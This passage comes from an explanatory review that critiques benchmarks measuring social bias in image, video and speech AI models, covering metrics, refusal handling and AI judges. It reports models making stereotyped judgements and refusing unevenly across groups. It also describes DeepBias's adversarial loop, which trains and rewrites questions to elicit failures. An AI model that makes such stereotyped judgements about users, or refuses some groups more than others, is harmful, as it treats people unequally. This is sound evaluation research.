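| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 5.4% | 7.1 points | 12.2% |
| InternVL3 | 88.1% | 7.8% | 2.8 points | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 6.9% | 4.4 points | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 21.9% | 99.0% | 0.7 points | 14.6% |

Llama 3.2 Vision had the smallest difference between groups because it made unsupported guesses about almost everyone. A tester who looked only at that difference would rate the least sound model as the fairest.

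GPT-5.2's middling soundness has a different explanation. It scored 67.4 percent on hiring, where the text gives the answers to 15 of the 21 questions. A model that got only those 15 right would score 71 percent, so GPT-5.2 must have missed some of them. It may have been too cautious and refused to answer. Khazaie and colleagues mark any reply that matches none of the options as wrong, so a refusal counts as an error.

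Khazaie and colleagues also compared how often each group received an adverse answer, such as "sick" or "suspect". The differences were mostly a few percentage points, but a small difference can be a large ratio when adverse answers are rare. When InternVL3 answered health questions, 0.1 percent of its answers about Asian faces were adverse, compared with 0.9 percent for Black faces, a ratio of nine. But with 171 Asian faces and six relevant questions, 0.1 percent is about one answer, and a second adverse answer would have roughly halved the ratio. Qwen3-VL's hiring answers are firmer evidence because the counts are larger. About 1.4 percent of its answers were adverse for men and 0.3 percent for women, or roughly 200 answers against 30. The researchers give no confidence intervals, so readers have to check the counts themselves. The photographs are also not counterfactual pairs, so expression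 or lighting may explain part of any difference.

### Questions that adapt to the model

Fixed tests lose their value when most models score close to 100 percent. On one set of picture questions, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 96.9 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96.5. *DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a test that searches for each model's weak points.

1. A language model writes 2,000 questions, each with descriptions of two or three people who differ in age, race or gender. An image generator draws the people.
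2. The model under test sees one picture at a time and answers "yes", "no" or "cannot determine". Neither the picture nor the question contains enough evidence, so only "cannot determine" counts as correct.
3. Li and colleagues train the question writer to produce more questions like those that drew a "yes" or "no". They do this twice.
4. A second language model rewrites each question three times, using the tested model's earlier answers to decide what to try next.

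On questions about age, InternVL3-8B's score fell from 91.4 to 83.1 percent after the training rounds and to 46.0 percent after the rewriting. Li and colleagues then ran the procedure against five open models at once and kept the resulting 55,204 questions as a fixed set. GPT-5.5 scored 91.1 percent on it, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91.0, Gemini 3 Pro 79.0 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 73.6. The first three are the newest commercial models in any of the studies discussed here, none of which tested GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

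Such a test measures how readily a model makes unsupported judgements about people. If a question asks whether a man leaving a shop committed a crime, both "yes" and "no" count as biased, even if the model says "no" for every face. A low score therefore does not show that the model treats people unequally. It also does not show how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the procedure selects questions that cause failures.

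The rewriting can also change what a question means. Li and colleagues want to catch harmful judgements about individuals, such as calling a woman unsuited to leadership, and not statistical differences, such as women wearing skirts more often than men. They therefore ban words like "likely" from their questions. But one question that originally asked whether a person had difficulty learning new technologies was rewritten to ask whether a volunteer would expect that person to need more help than others. A model that answers "yes" may be accurately predicting the volunteer's prejudice. Human reviewers approved 95.2 percent of a sample of 1,500 questions, so such cases may be uncommon, or the reviewers may have judged them more leniently.

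### Free descriptions and forms

Describing pictures is an attractive test because models rarely refuse to do it, but without matched images, a word count cannot separate a model's bias from the contents of the photographs. Huang and colleagues had each model describe every photograph 16 times and looked for words that were unusually common for one group. "Doctor" was typical of descriptions of men and "nurse" of descriptions of women. But a description is supposed to follow the picture, and these pictures came from a web search, so the differences may reflect what the pictures showed. The typical words for Asian people included "laptop" and "desk", and those for White people included "pasta". Gemini's lists also contained "embiid" and "nowitzki", the surnames of two basketball players, so it had apparently identified them.

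In another implicit task, models received a picture of a partly completed personal-details form and had to guess the missing entries. They tended to link Asian people with Buddhism and creative jobs with painting as a hobby. Human raters considered most of the 370 strongest links at least moderately biased. Huang and colleagues conclude that models show more bias here than when they answer explicit questions, but the evidence for that comparison is weak. The implicit and explicit tasks use different measures, the instructions invited the models to guess, and the analysis excluded only links that rested on a single form, so some strong links may be due to chance. The form also shows no person, so the task tests associations between written words, even though the words appear in an image.

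### Tasks unrelated to the person

Some of the researchers who studied confounds in gender benchmarks have since proposed a way to avoid refusals altogether. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, August 2026) reports that earlier benchmarks no longer produce enough usable answers. In a sample of 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks, GPT-5 refused 49 to 97 percent, depending on the benchmark, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81 to 100 percent.

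Hirota and colleagues instead make the person in the photograph the user. The prompt says "I've attached my photo" and then asks for one of three tasks unrelated to the photo. The model does not have to judge anyone, so it has no reason to refuse, and none of the five models checked refused any of the sampled prompts. The photographs are FairFace close-ups, chosen so that the groups match on other attributes. For example, the women and men have the same mix of ages and races.

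- **Stories.** The model writes a short story about an imaginary person, including the character's job, wealth, education, field of study, family situation and personality. There are 500 photographs per group. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, extracts these details from the stories.
- **Explanations.** The model explains one of 120 college-level terms from mathematics, physics, computer science, art, literature and music. Qwen3-32B compares the explanations given to different groups and picks the most technical one.
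- **Exams.** The model answers multiple-choice questions from six college subjects, and the researchers compare its accuracy for each group of users.

The test assumes that a fair model may ignore the photograph or give the character the user's gender. It also assumes that the user's group should not affect the character's job, the difficulty of an explanation or the accuracy of an answer.

### Total variation distance

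All three tasks use the same measure. Total variation distance (TVD) adds up how far each group's share is from an equal share, then halves the total:

TVD = ½ × Σ |observed share − equal share|

Suppose a model writes 100 stories about engineers, 70 for male users and 30 for female users, and that equal numbers of men and women used it. The equal share is 0.50, so

TVD = ½ × (|0.70 − 0.50| + |0.30 − 0.50|) = 0.20

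With two groups, the largest possible value is 0.50, which occurs when one group gets every engineer. The study's appendix therefore divides the result by 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of groups, so that the maximum is always 1. Here, 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40, which would appear in the published scores as 40. Without this step, the score would be 20. With two groups, the normalised score is the difference between the two shares, so a score of 14.5 corresponds to an average split of about 57 to 43.

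For stories, Hirota and colleagues compute a score for each job and average the scores, then do the same for the other details. The table shows 8 of the 20 models. A score of zero means no measured difference, and 100 is the maximum.

| Model | Stories, gender / race | Explanations, gender / race | Exams, gender / race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 / 16.8 | 3.6 / 4.6 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3 / 19.5 | 4.9 / 4.9 | 1.1 / 0.9 |
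| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 / 17.7 | 3.4 / 3.8 | 1.3 / 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 / 21.2 | 6.9 / 3.9 | 1.5 / 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.6 / 23.7 | 11.6 / 5.9 | 1.4 / 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.3 / 21.9 | 3.8 / 4.7 | 1.7 / 1.9 |
| InternVL3-14B | 37.6 / 24.5 | 14.4 / 6.4 | 1.6 / 0.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.0 / 26.5 | 2.9 / 4.3 | 1.4 / 0.9 |

The four commercial models averaged 19.0 on stories, and the 16 open ones averaged 29.3. Their averages on explanations were almost the same (4.5 and 4.7). Many of the story differences followed familiar stereotypes. GPT-4o wrote more often about mechanics for men and nurses for women, and its example stories included a middle-class character for a White user and a poor one for a Black user.

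### How much of the score is chance

TVD cannot be negative, so random variation always pushes it up. If a job appears in only two stories, even an unbiased model will assign the same gender in both half the time. It then scores 100 for that job, and otherwise 0, for an average of 50. An unbiased model's expected score is about 25 with 10 appearances and about 8 with 100. For seven race groups, it is about 25 with 20 appearances. The published race scores for stories range from 17 to 28.

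Hirota and colleagues state no minimum number of appearances for a job, and rare jobs count as much as common ones in the average, so part of each story score is probably chance. A model that invents more varied jobs will also score higher without being more biased, which complicates the comparison between commercial and open models. The bias is real, because chance would not produce the consistent pattern of mechanics for men and nurses for women, but its size is uncertain. A simple remedy is to shuffle the group labels many times and recompute the score each time. Only the amount by which the true score exceeds the shuffled scores is evidence of bias.

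The explanation scores have the same problem on a smaller scale. Each subject has about 2,000 comparisons between a man's and a woman's explanation, so chance alone would produce a score of roughly 2 or more. Gemma 3 27B and InternVL3-14B scored 10 and above, which is well above that level, but most models' scores of 2 to 4 are not.

The exam task's formula divides the difference between two accuracies by their sum, so the same difference gives a more accurate model a lower bias score. A two-point difference gives a score of 2.5 for a model that is right about 40 percent of the time and 1.1 for one that is right about 90 percent of the time. Hirota and colleagues found that models with better results on a general image benchmark had much lower bias scores on the exam task (a correlation of −0.81 for gender), but at least some of that relationship comes from the formula.

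### One task does not predict another

InternVL3.5-14B had the highest gender score of all 20 models on stories but one of the lower scores on explanations. Across models, correlations between scores on different tasks ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Gender and race scores within the same task were more closely related, with correlations of 0.49 for stories, 0.60 for explanations and 0.93 for exams.

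Hirota and colleagues conclude that a model's low score on one task does little to predict its scores on the others. With only 20 models, a measured correlation of 0.21 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.60, and random variation in the scores makes correlations look weaker than they are. So the study does not prove that the biases are unrelated, but it gives testers no reason to skip a task. Someone who wants to use a model as a tutor should test explanations rather than stories.

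To test whether a photograph has more effect than a written self-description, researchers compared two models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which received photographs, had a gender score of 27.32 on stories. Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model that received sentences such as "Hi! I'm a woman", scored 21.43. The difference could come from the photographs, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's additional training or from how varied the stories were. Giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B the written sentences instead of photographs would have been a better comparison.

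### Whether an equal split is the right standard

In the 70/30 example, the standard requires the model to write about engineers as often for women as for men, whatever share of the fictional engineers are women. One objection is that most real engineers are men, but employment statistics are little help in deciding what kind of fictional character a particular user should get.

A more serious problem is that the score does not show where the stereotype comes from. Suppose a model always gives the character the user's gender, which the test allows, and makes 14 percent of male characters and 6 percent of female characters engineers, producing a 70/30 split. The model might produce the same characters if someone typed "write about a man" or "write about a woman" without a photograph. In that case the bias comes from how the model writes male and female characters, not from what it infers about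 the user, and changing how it handles the photograph would not address the cause. A tester can separate these two sources by specifying the character's gender in the prompt.

People also disagree about when a model may adapt to its user. Hirota and colleagues argue that a face shows nothing about what someone knows, so a model that simplifies an explanation for a woman must be relying on a stereotype. They left out age because simpler explanations for children are reasonable. Their argument is strong for exams, where nobody benefits from a wrong answer, and for explanations. In the explanation prompt, the user asks the model to teach the term "so that I can understand it". That gives the model a reason to adjust the level, but a person's gender or race is still a poor guide to it.

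The argument is weaker for stories. Someone who attaches a photograph may want a character who resembles them, and that resemblance can include family life or interests. It is harder to justify differences in jobs and wealth this way, particularly when the Black user gets the poor character. A tester can reduce this disagreement by reporting each detail separately. For example, GPT-5's gender score was 18.9 for jobs and 11.5 for family situation.

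### When "unsure" counts as a refusal

Hirota and colleagues define a refusal as any answer that they cannot use to calculate a difference between groups, including both "I cannot answer" and "Unsure". GPT-5's highest refusal rate, 97 percent, was on the gender benchmark that lists "unsure" as one of its three options, so many of those refusals may be valid answers to the question. The researchers do not report the two kinds of refusal separately.

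Other testers count declining to answer as success. On SB-Bench, the early version of the BBQ-V photograph set, Hirota and colleagues recorded a refusal rate of 83 percent for GPT-5. Li and colleagues scored the newer GPT-5.5 at 95.8 percent on the benchmark's age, race and gender questions because they counted "cannot determine" as correct. The models differ, but the main disagreement is about how to interpret "cannot determine". It is the right answer if the test is whether a model avoids guessing about strangers, but useless for testing whether the model treats groups differently when it has to produce something.

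Under this definition, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model, had a refusal rate of 90 percent on SB-Bench, higher than GPT-5's. This gives reason to doubt that the rates measure how strict commercial models are.

A model can also answer "cannot tell" often because it defaults to that answer, or because it reads the picture poorly. On Melange, LLaVA-OneVision-7B chose "unknown" for 8 percent of the bias questions and Qwen2.5-VL-72B for 90 percent, although both could read the pictures about equally well. A tester can check for a default answer by including questions that have an answer. Khazaie and colleagues included such questions, but Rezaei and colleagues did not.

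### Refusals that fall unevenly

Discarding refusals is risky because a model can refuse one group more than another. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) asked six models about generated pictures of people from five racial groups and found refusal rates from 0 to 65 percent. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model, refused most often, for pictures of Asian people. Differences between groups remained with real photographs from FairFace, though that test used only ten pictures per group.

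Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, examined what happens to such differences during scoring. In a text-only test, they asked three small open models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, for example as tenants or co-workers. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Many bias studies remove refusals before scoring, which would have hidden this difference.

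Putting the refusals back did not solve the problem. Without them, Llama 3.1, acting as its own judge, flagged answers about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. Including them lowered the ratio to 2.03, because the judge rated most refusals as harmless. Llama refused more often when asked about North Koreans, and those refusals made its treatment of them look better. Each judge rated one answer at a time, so its ratings could not reflect the difference in refusal rates between the groups.

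Even finding the refusals takes care. In a second set of prompts, a search for phrases such as "I can't" initially missed 20 refusals, all about North Koreans, because they contained a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. The error reduced the measured ratio between the groups from 1.76 to 1.15.

Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the bias in the answers. They also suggest a separate category for responses that open with a disclaimer and then answer the question. Adding a separate "cannot tell" category would settle much of the dispute over "unsure", because readers could apply either definition to the same data.

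### Language models as judges

Models produce too much free text for people to read it all, so testers often have another language model score it. Such a judge's reliability depends heavily on what it has to decide. Kashif and colleagues gave the same 63 refusals to four judges and asked whether each refusal was biased. Gemma 3 1B flagged 98 percent of them, Gemma 3 4B 86 percent, Llama 3.1 14 percent and Mistral 2 percent. HurtLex, an older tool that lists hateful words, flagged every refusal because the list includes "can", which the software had split off from "can't".

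Some of the open questions in FairLens ask what mistaken concerns a security officer might have about the person shown. A good answer has to name a prejudice, so the judge has the difficult task of deciding whether the model is reporting the prejudice or endorsing it. The flagged answers may include both kinds.

Hirota and colleagues gave their judge a narrower question, which of several explanations is more technical. They shuffled the explanations and did not tell the judge who the users were. The judge's choices matched people's on 97 of 100 pairs, and allowing ties barely changed the average score (4.71 against 4.68). For the stories, using two other language models to extract the details produced nearly the same ranking of models, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99.

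That is good evidence for the judge, but the human check covered pairs of explanations for women and men, not the harder choice among seven explanations in the race test. Many of the explanation scores are also so small that a few errors matter. If the judge is wrong 3 percent of the time and all the errors favour one gender, the score moves by up to 6 points, which is more than most models' gender score on that task. A tester should therefore have people check a sample from every group and look at both how many errors there are and which group they favour.

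## Testing video and speech

Video and speech tests can address the same kinds of questions as image tests, but they are harder to control. Two people who perform the same action on film still move differently, and two people who read the same sentence differ in pitch and speed as well as accent. Testers can also easily overestimate how much evidence they have, because a hundred recordings of one speaker reveal little about how a model treats other speakers with the same accent.

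### What time adds

Long videos lose the most detail to frame sampling. *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limited every model to 64 frames, although the videos lasted from five seconds to more than half an hour. At that limit, a model gets about one frame every 28 seconds from a 30-minute video. If one group's clips are longer than another's, the model sees that group in less detail, and the difference in accuracy can look like bias. Testers should match clip lengths across groups and record how many frames the model received. They can also repeat the test with slightly different sampling points. If that changes the answers about as much as changing the group does, the choice of frames may explain the difference.

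People also change what they are doing during a clip. Elobaid built this into a test by joining neighbouring segments in which the same person did different things, such as standing and then walking. In a bias test, such changes mean a model can be accurate and still unfair. If a clip shows a calm conversation and then an argument, a model could mention only the argument when the speakers are Black and only the conversation when they are White. Each description would be correct, so the tester has to compare what the model leaves out for each group.

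How a model interprets the start of a video may also influence how it describes the rest. Wang and colleagues tested this with 50 generated videos in which the story changes direction, typically 15 seconds into a 30-second video. They compared each model's interpretation of the first part with its interpretation of the whole. GPT-4o scored 88.6 percent, Gemini 1.5 Pro 70.5 and Oryx-34B, an open model, 15.9. These percentages fit a total of 44 videos, not 50, so some results are probably missing.

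The score was supposed to count correct adjustments, but the AI judge checked only whether the two impressions were similar, so it could not distinguish justified changes from arbitrary ones. Wang and colleagues varied the gender, race and age of the people shown but published no results by group, so their test doesn't show whether models revise a bad first impression more readily for some people than for others.

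To find out, a tester would need pairs of videos that differ only in the person shown. Suppose the first half shows someone pulling at a car door at night, and the second half shows them finding their key and driving away. The tester asks how suspicious the person seems, from 0 to 100, after the first half and, in a separate conversation, after the whole video. The difference in how far the model revises its impression is

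D = (first half − whole video, group A) − (first half − whole video, group B)

If the model's suspicion starts at 60 for both groups, then drops to 20 for group A but only to 40 for group B, D is 20.

### The fairness tests in two video benchmarks

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues, published in June 2025, covers 23 models, the newest of which is Claude 4 Sonnet. It has four other fairness tests.

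| Test | Material | Measure | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing people | 1,592 existing videos | "Stereotype rate" | 18.0% (Oryx-34B) to 74.3% (MiniCPM-V-2.6) |
| Choosing between opposing views or lifestyles | 50 pairs of generated videos | Refusals | 2% (three open models) to 78% (Claude 4 Sonnet) |
| Judging whether someone is qualified for their job | Generated videos of six professions | p-value for gender, age and skin tone | 0.00 to 0.99 |
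| Agreeing with stereotypes | 261 statements, each with a related video | Agreement | 0.4% (ShareGPT4Video) to 21.2% (TPO) |

The results of the description test are ambiguous because the published instructions tell the judge to answer "yes" if a description is fair, but the scoring formula counts "yes" as a stereotype. Either the instructions or the formula may be a misprint, so a "stereotype rate" of 18 percent could mean that 18 percent of the descriptions were biased or that only 18 percent were fair. The judge also had to reject inaccurate descriptions, so the score mixes visual errors with bias.

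In the job test, Wang and colleagues read high p-values as a sign of persistent bias, but a high p-value means that the statistical test detected no link between the answer and the person's gender, age or skin tone. Thirteen of the 22 models listed have the same three p-values (0.97, 0.89 and 0.99) when the prompt does not describe the person. The most likely explanation is that they gave the same answer about everyone. Across all models and prompts, five of 132 p-values are below 0.05, which is no more than chance would produce. LLaVA-OneVision-72B accounts for three of the five, so it might deserve a closer look.

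Asking a model to choose between opposing views tests whether it avoids stating opinions, not whether it treats people equally. In the agreement test, an irrelevant video sometimes affected the answers more than a relevant one. Video-ChatGPT-7B agreed with 18.9 percent of the stereotypes when it was shown a related video and 45.8 percent when it was shown visual noise. Testers who add video to a text test therefore need a control with meaningless video, because the answers may change for reasons unrelated to what the video shows.

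A second benchmark, *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, November 2025), tested 19 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used 2,824 videos of people introducing themselves, spread evenly across gender, skin tone and age. For each video, the model estimated how likely the speaker was to have the higher-status job in a pair, such as doctor rather than nurse. The gender score is the average estimate for men minus the average for women, on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores ranged from −0.075 to 0.122 across the models, most of which associated men with the higher-status job.

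The second test used 2,000 YouTube clips that crowd workers had already rated for how likely the speaker was to get a job interview. Potter and colleagues subtracted the human rating from the model's rating and compared the remainder across groups:

score = average(model − human, group A) − average(model − human, group B)

One model, VideoLLaMA2.1-7B, favoured men over women by 7.8 points out of 100. All 19 models favoured Black candidates over White and Asian ones, and most favoured Asian candidates least.

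Subtracting the human rating is meant to control for how well each person presented themselves, but it works only if the human raters were fair. Suppose they gave White speakers an average of 55 and equally good Black speakers 45. A model that gave everyone 50 would appear to favour Black candidates by 10 points. The result for Black candidates may therefore reflect the raters' prejudice, the models' preference or both. A tester could separate these explanations by having actors of different races give the same interview answer. The models may also have rated people without sound, since Potter and colleagues mention in another part of the benchmark that they provided none.

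A third test used questions about historical figures, each with an accurate portrait and an inaccurate one that changed the figure's race or gender. GPT-4o chose wrongly 33.2 percent of the time when the portraits appeared one after the other in a video, compared with 15.2 percent in an earlier benchmark that put them in a single image. Potter and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker video skills. Bias scores from images therefore can't replace scores from video, even when the pictures are the same.

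### Whether larger models are more biased

Potter and colleagues found that larger models had stronger stereotypes about status. Model size had a correlation of 0.547 (p = 0.015) with the tendency to give men the better job, and 0.655 (p = 0.002) with the tendency to give it to older people. With 19 models, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.80. The calculation also includes GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. But the trend remained when the researchers compared models within the same family, where a tenfold increase in size went with a rise of about 0.036 in the gender score.

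The age result may be partly reasonable, because a 50-year-old is more likely than a 20-year-old to be a professor. Larger models may have learned more about who holds which job, which would also explain their better results on the historical portraits. This might explain the gender result too, but it hardly justifies it, since the model's only evidence about the individual is how they look and present themselves.

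Wang and colleagues report the opposite trend. In their description test, the stereotype rate fell from 70.5 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 30.7 percent for the 72-billion-parameter version, and from 43.7 percent for the smaller LLaVA-Video model to 20.0 percent for the larger one. If the judge's "yes" actually meant "fair", the larger models did worse, in line with Potter and colleagues' results. The agreement test is inconclusive. The larger Qwen model agreed with more stereotypes than the smaller one (15.0 versus 6.5 percent with related videos), but the two LLaVA-Video models differed by less than half a point. The evidence that size increases bias is strongest for guesses about status, and testers should not assume it applies to other tasks.

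### The same four models on faces, actions and voices

Elobaid's April 2026 study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with small versions of three open models: Gemma 3n, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4 Multimodal. Gemini had the smallest gap in face-matching accuracy, 14 points between Asian women and its best-recognised groups. Gemma's accuracy ranged from 64.2 percent for Indian women to 82.0 percent for Black women, and Phi-4's from 55.0 percent for Indian women to 81.0 percent for White men. Qwen's lowest accuracy was 58.0 percent, for Asian women. Replacing Gemini with Phi-4 would therefore reduce accuracy for every group and make Indian women, rather than Asian women, the group with the least accurate results.

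The video results look much fairer, but this may be because the models usually gave the same answer. They had to name an action such as sitting, walking or waving, and between 66 and 88 percent of their answers were "standing". A model that usually answers "standing" will be about equally accurate for two groups if both stand equally often, whether or not it can follow what they do. Accuracy differed by only a few points between women and men or between skin tones. Gemini, for example, was right 85.3 percent of the time for women and 82.6 percent for men.

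The small number of videos is another reason for caution. With 20 samples per group, a single error changes a group's accuracy by five percentage points. If a model got 17 of 20 clips right for one group, a standard test for small samples (Fisher's exact test) would find a significant difference only if the model got 10 or fewer right for another, a gap of at least 35 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between accuracies of 85 and 80 percent, a tester would need about 900 independent clips per group. With 20 equally weighted clips, accuracies would be multiples of five percent, but the published ones, such as 85.3 percent, are not. Elobaid may have scored several segments per video, but the effective sample size is unclear. The small gaps are therefore weak evidence that video is fairer than other inputs.

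Audio results were generally worse, though not for every task. The table shows the model's accuracy on the same videos when it received either a picture or the sound. An estimated age counts as correct if it is within five years.

| Model | Gender from picture | Gender from voice | Age from picture | Age from voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.5% | 99.6% | 63.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 3n | 94.4% | 80.9% | 52.5% | 36.4% |
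| Qwen2.5-Omni | 95.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% | 30.6% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 48.8% | 55.5% | 42.8% | 25.6% |

Many of the largest gaps between groups come from default guesses. Phi-4 identified 95.0 percent of women and 1.7 percent of men by voice because it answered "female" 91.7 percent of the time. Gemini estimated age correctly for 95.0 percent of speakers under 30 on this collection, and for no more than 26 percent of any older group. On Common Voice, a second collection with shorter clips, the same model was right for 90.0 percent of speakers in their thirties, 25.0 percent of those under 30 and none of those over 50. Its most common guess there was 35, which is close enough for almost anyone in their thirties. Testing on only one collection would give a misleading picture of which age group Gemini serves best. Publishing the most frequent answer next to the accuracy, as Elobaid does, makes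 this problem visible.

Transcription also varied greatly by language. Elobaid measured word accuracy:

word accuracy = 100 × (1 − (substituted + missing + added words) / words in the correct transcript)

The result can be negative. If someone says five words and the model writes eight entirely different ones, the five substitutions and three additions give an accuracy of −60. On Common Voice, Gemini scored 82.4 for English but 35.7 for Telugu, while Qwen scored 96.6 for Spanish and −49.2 for Telugu. The scores are not strictly comparable because the amount of meaning in a word varies between languages, but a model with a negative score would be of very little use to a Telugu speaker.

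What people say can cause errors too. In the longer recordings, English speakers read the opening of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, in which a train approaches St Petersburg. Gemma wrote 19.2 percent of these transcripts in Russian, and Elobaid attributes this to the mention of the city. If only one group had read that passage, the error would have looked like a bias against its members. Speech tests that compare groups should therefore have everyone read the same text.

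### The same words in twelve cloned voices

In the voice-cloning experiment of March 2026, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues kept the words constant and changed the voice.

1. They wrote 40 questions on everyday subjects and made a second version of each with hesitations.
2. They chose six accents: Chinese, Eastern European, Indian, Latin American, mainstream US and southern British. For each, they picked one male-presenting and one female-presenting speaker at random from a collection of recordings.
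3. A voice-cloning system read all 80 prompts in each of the 12 voices, which gave 960 recordings.
4. Three models, LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, answered every recording, for a total of 2,880 answers.
5. Gemini 3 Flash judged the answers without knowing who had asked. In a final step, 18 people judged a sample of them.

The researchers also checked whether the models could understand the voices. OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni transcribed every accent with error rates between 5.8 and 9.1 percent, so poor recognition is unlikely to explain any gap in their answers. LFM2-Audio's error rate was 57.4 percent for Eastern European speech and 15.1 percent for southern British speech, but it sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it, so these error rates don't reliably measure how well it understood either accent. It also had the largest difference in helpfulness, 0.59 points on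 a five-point scale, between the same two accents, and mishearing remains a possible cause.

The four ways of judging the answers gave different results.

| Method | Judge | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each answer from 1 to 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 2,880 answers | No significant effect of accent (p = 0.33) |
| Choosing the better of two answers | Gemini 3 Flash | 1,350 pairs | Eastern European accents lost more often than they won (p = 0.007) |
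| Choosing the best and worst of six | Gemini 3 Flash | 238 sets | No accent differed significantly from US English (all p > 0.37) |
| Choosing the best and worst of four | 18 people | 420 sets | Eastern European (p < 0.001) and Chinese (p = 0.004) accents ranked below US English |

A five-point scale can hide small differences, particularly since the judge gave a large share of the answers a 3. Comparing two answers directly forces the judge to choose, which makes the test more sensitive. But the p-value of 0.007 has weaknesses besides the number of accents the researchers could have tested. They chose the scenarios for the pairwise comparison partly by how much bias the earlier ratings had shown, so an answer that was poor by chance could help get its scenario selected and then lose in the comparison too. The significance test also treated all comparisons as independent, although each answer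 appeared in five of them, once against each other accent, so one bad answer could produce five losses.

The human result is stronger. Based on the published estimates, people would prefer the answer given to the US voice over the answer given to the Eastern European voice about 64 percent of the time, excluding ties. They could not hear the voices, so they weren't reacting to the accent. People and the AI judge agreed on the worst answer in 61.4 percent of the 44 sets they both assessed, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues conclude that people are more sensitive to these differences than AI judges. That is plausible, but 18 people made all 420 judgements, so the judgements are not fully independent.

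No analysis of the answers can make up for the small number of voices. Each combination of accent and gender had a single speaker, so the results for "Eastern European women" come from one woman. Answers to her voice had an average helpfulness of 3.15, the lowest of the 12 voices. Answers to the Eastern European man averaged about 3.53, 0.09 below the highest score. The problem in the ratings was therefore largely confined to one voice, and her pitch, speaking style or some flaw in the cloning could be responsible. The man's voice did less well in the pairwise comparisons, winning about 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the woman's.

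With only 12 voices, even the clearest possible pattern in the average scores would not be convincing evidence about accents, however many questions the researchers asked. If accent made no difference, the chance that a particular accent would have both the lowest-scoring man and the lowest-scoring woman is 1 in 36, and the chance that this would happen to at least one of the six accents is 1 in 6.

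Poor answers were vague rather than rude. In the pairwise comparisons, 88 percent of the judgements about respectfulness were ties. Many of the answers rated low for helpfulness lacked specific advice, and their median length was 269 characters, compared with 517 for those rated high. Qwen3-Omni, the strongest of the three models, produced only four of the 879 low-rated answers. A gap in helpfulness found in a weak model may therefore be much smaller in a better one.

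### Recorded voices and open-ended tasks

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real people and many more speakers. For gender, it used short neutral sentences performed by 91 actors. For accent, it used recordings of 406 people reading the same English paragraph. Between them, they had six first languages, including Arabic, Korean and Spanish. Twelve models were given the recordings and performed five tasks: writing a story, suggesting hobbies, reviewing a job candidate, casting an actor and advising a luxury shopper. The newest commercial model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

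Lin and colleagues scored the answers with total variation distance, on a scale from 0 to 100, as Hirota and colleagues did in their story test with photographs, but they corrected two weaknesses of that test. They left out any detail, such as a job or hobby, that appeared fewer than ten times, and they estimated how large a score chance would produce by shuffling the group labels 10,000 times. They shuffled the labels by speaker rather than by recording, so that a hundred clips of one unusual voice would not count as a hundred independent pieces of evidence. They also corrected for the number of tests.

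| Task | Average gender score | Models with a significant gender effect | Average accent score | Models with a significant accent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 14.0 | 12 of 12 | 12.3 | 6 of 12 |
| Writing a story | 12.1 | 12 of 12 | 9.9 | 6 of 12 |
| Advising a shopper | 10.6 | 12 of 12 | 11.7 | 3 of 12 |
| Casting an actor | 6.1 | 12 of 12 | 8.3 | 3 of 12 |
| Reviewing a candidate | 1.9 | 5 of 12 | 2.3 | 1 of 12 |

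The average scores for gender and accent are similar, but the evidence for a gender effect is much stronger. Chance produces higher scores when there are six groups and only one recording per speaker. For example, Gemma 3n E2B's accent score of 16.4 for hobbies was not significant, while several gender scores below 4 were. The raw scores in the two columns are therefore not comparable.

The highest score was 45.9, for the hobbies that an open model called DeSTA2.5-Audio suggested to women and men. It recommended cooking and yoga more often to women and hiking and martial arts more often to men. With two groups, such a score means that about 54 percent of the suggestions overlap, so Lin and colleagues exaggerate when they write that the two distributions barely overlap. The difference is still large. Gemini scored 20.2 on the same task.

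The accent results were similar in a second collection of 24 speakers. The models ranked in a similar order (a correlation of 0.76), DeSTA again had the most bias, and suggesting hobbies again had the highest average score of any task. Agreement between two collections with different speakers and different sentences is better evidence than a low p-value in either one.

The prompts make the effect of a voice easy to find. In the hobby task, the user says a neutral sentence and the prompt asks for suggestions based on "the implicit context from the audio", so the voice is almost the only thing that could distinguish one user from another. The casting task likewise tells the model to judge the actor by their delivery. If users in the hobby task also said that they enjoy chess, they may get much the same advice whatever their voices sound like. A tester could check this by adding such a detail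 to the recording.

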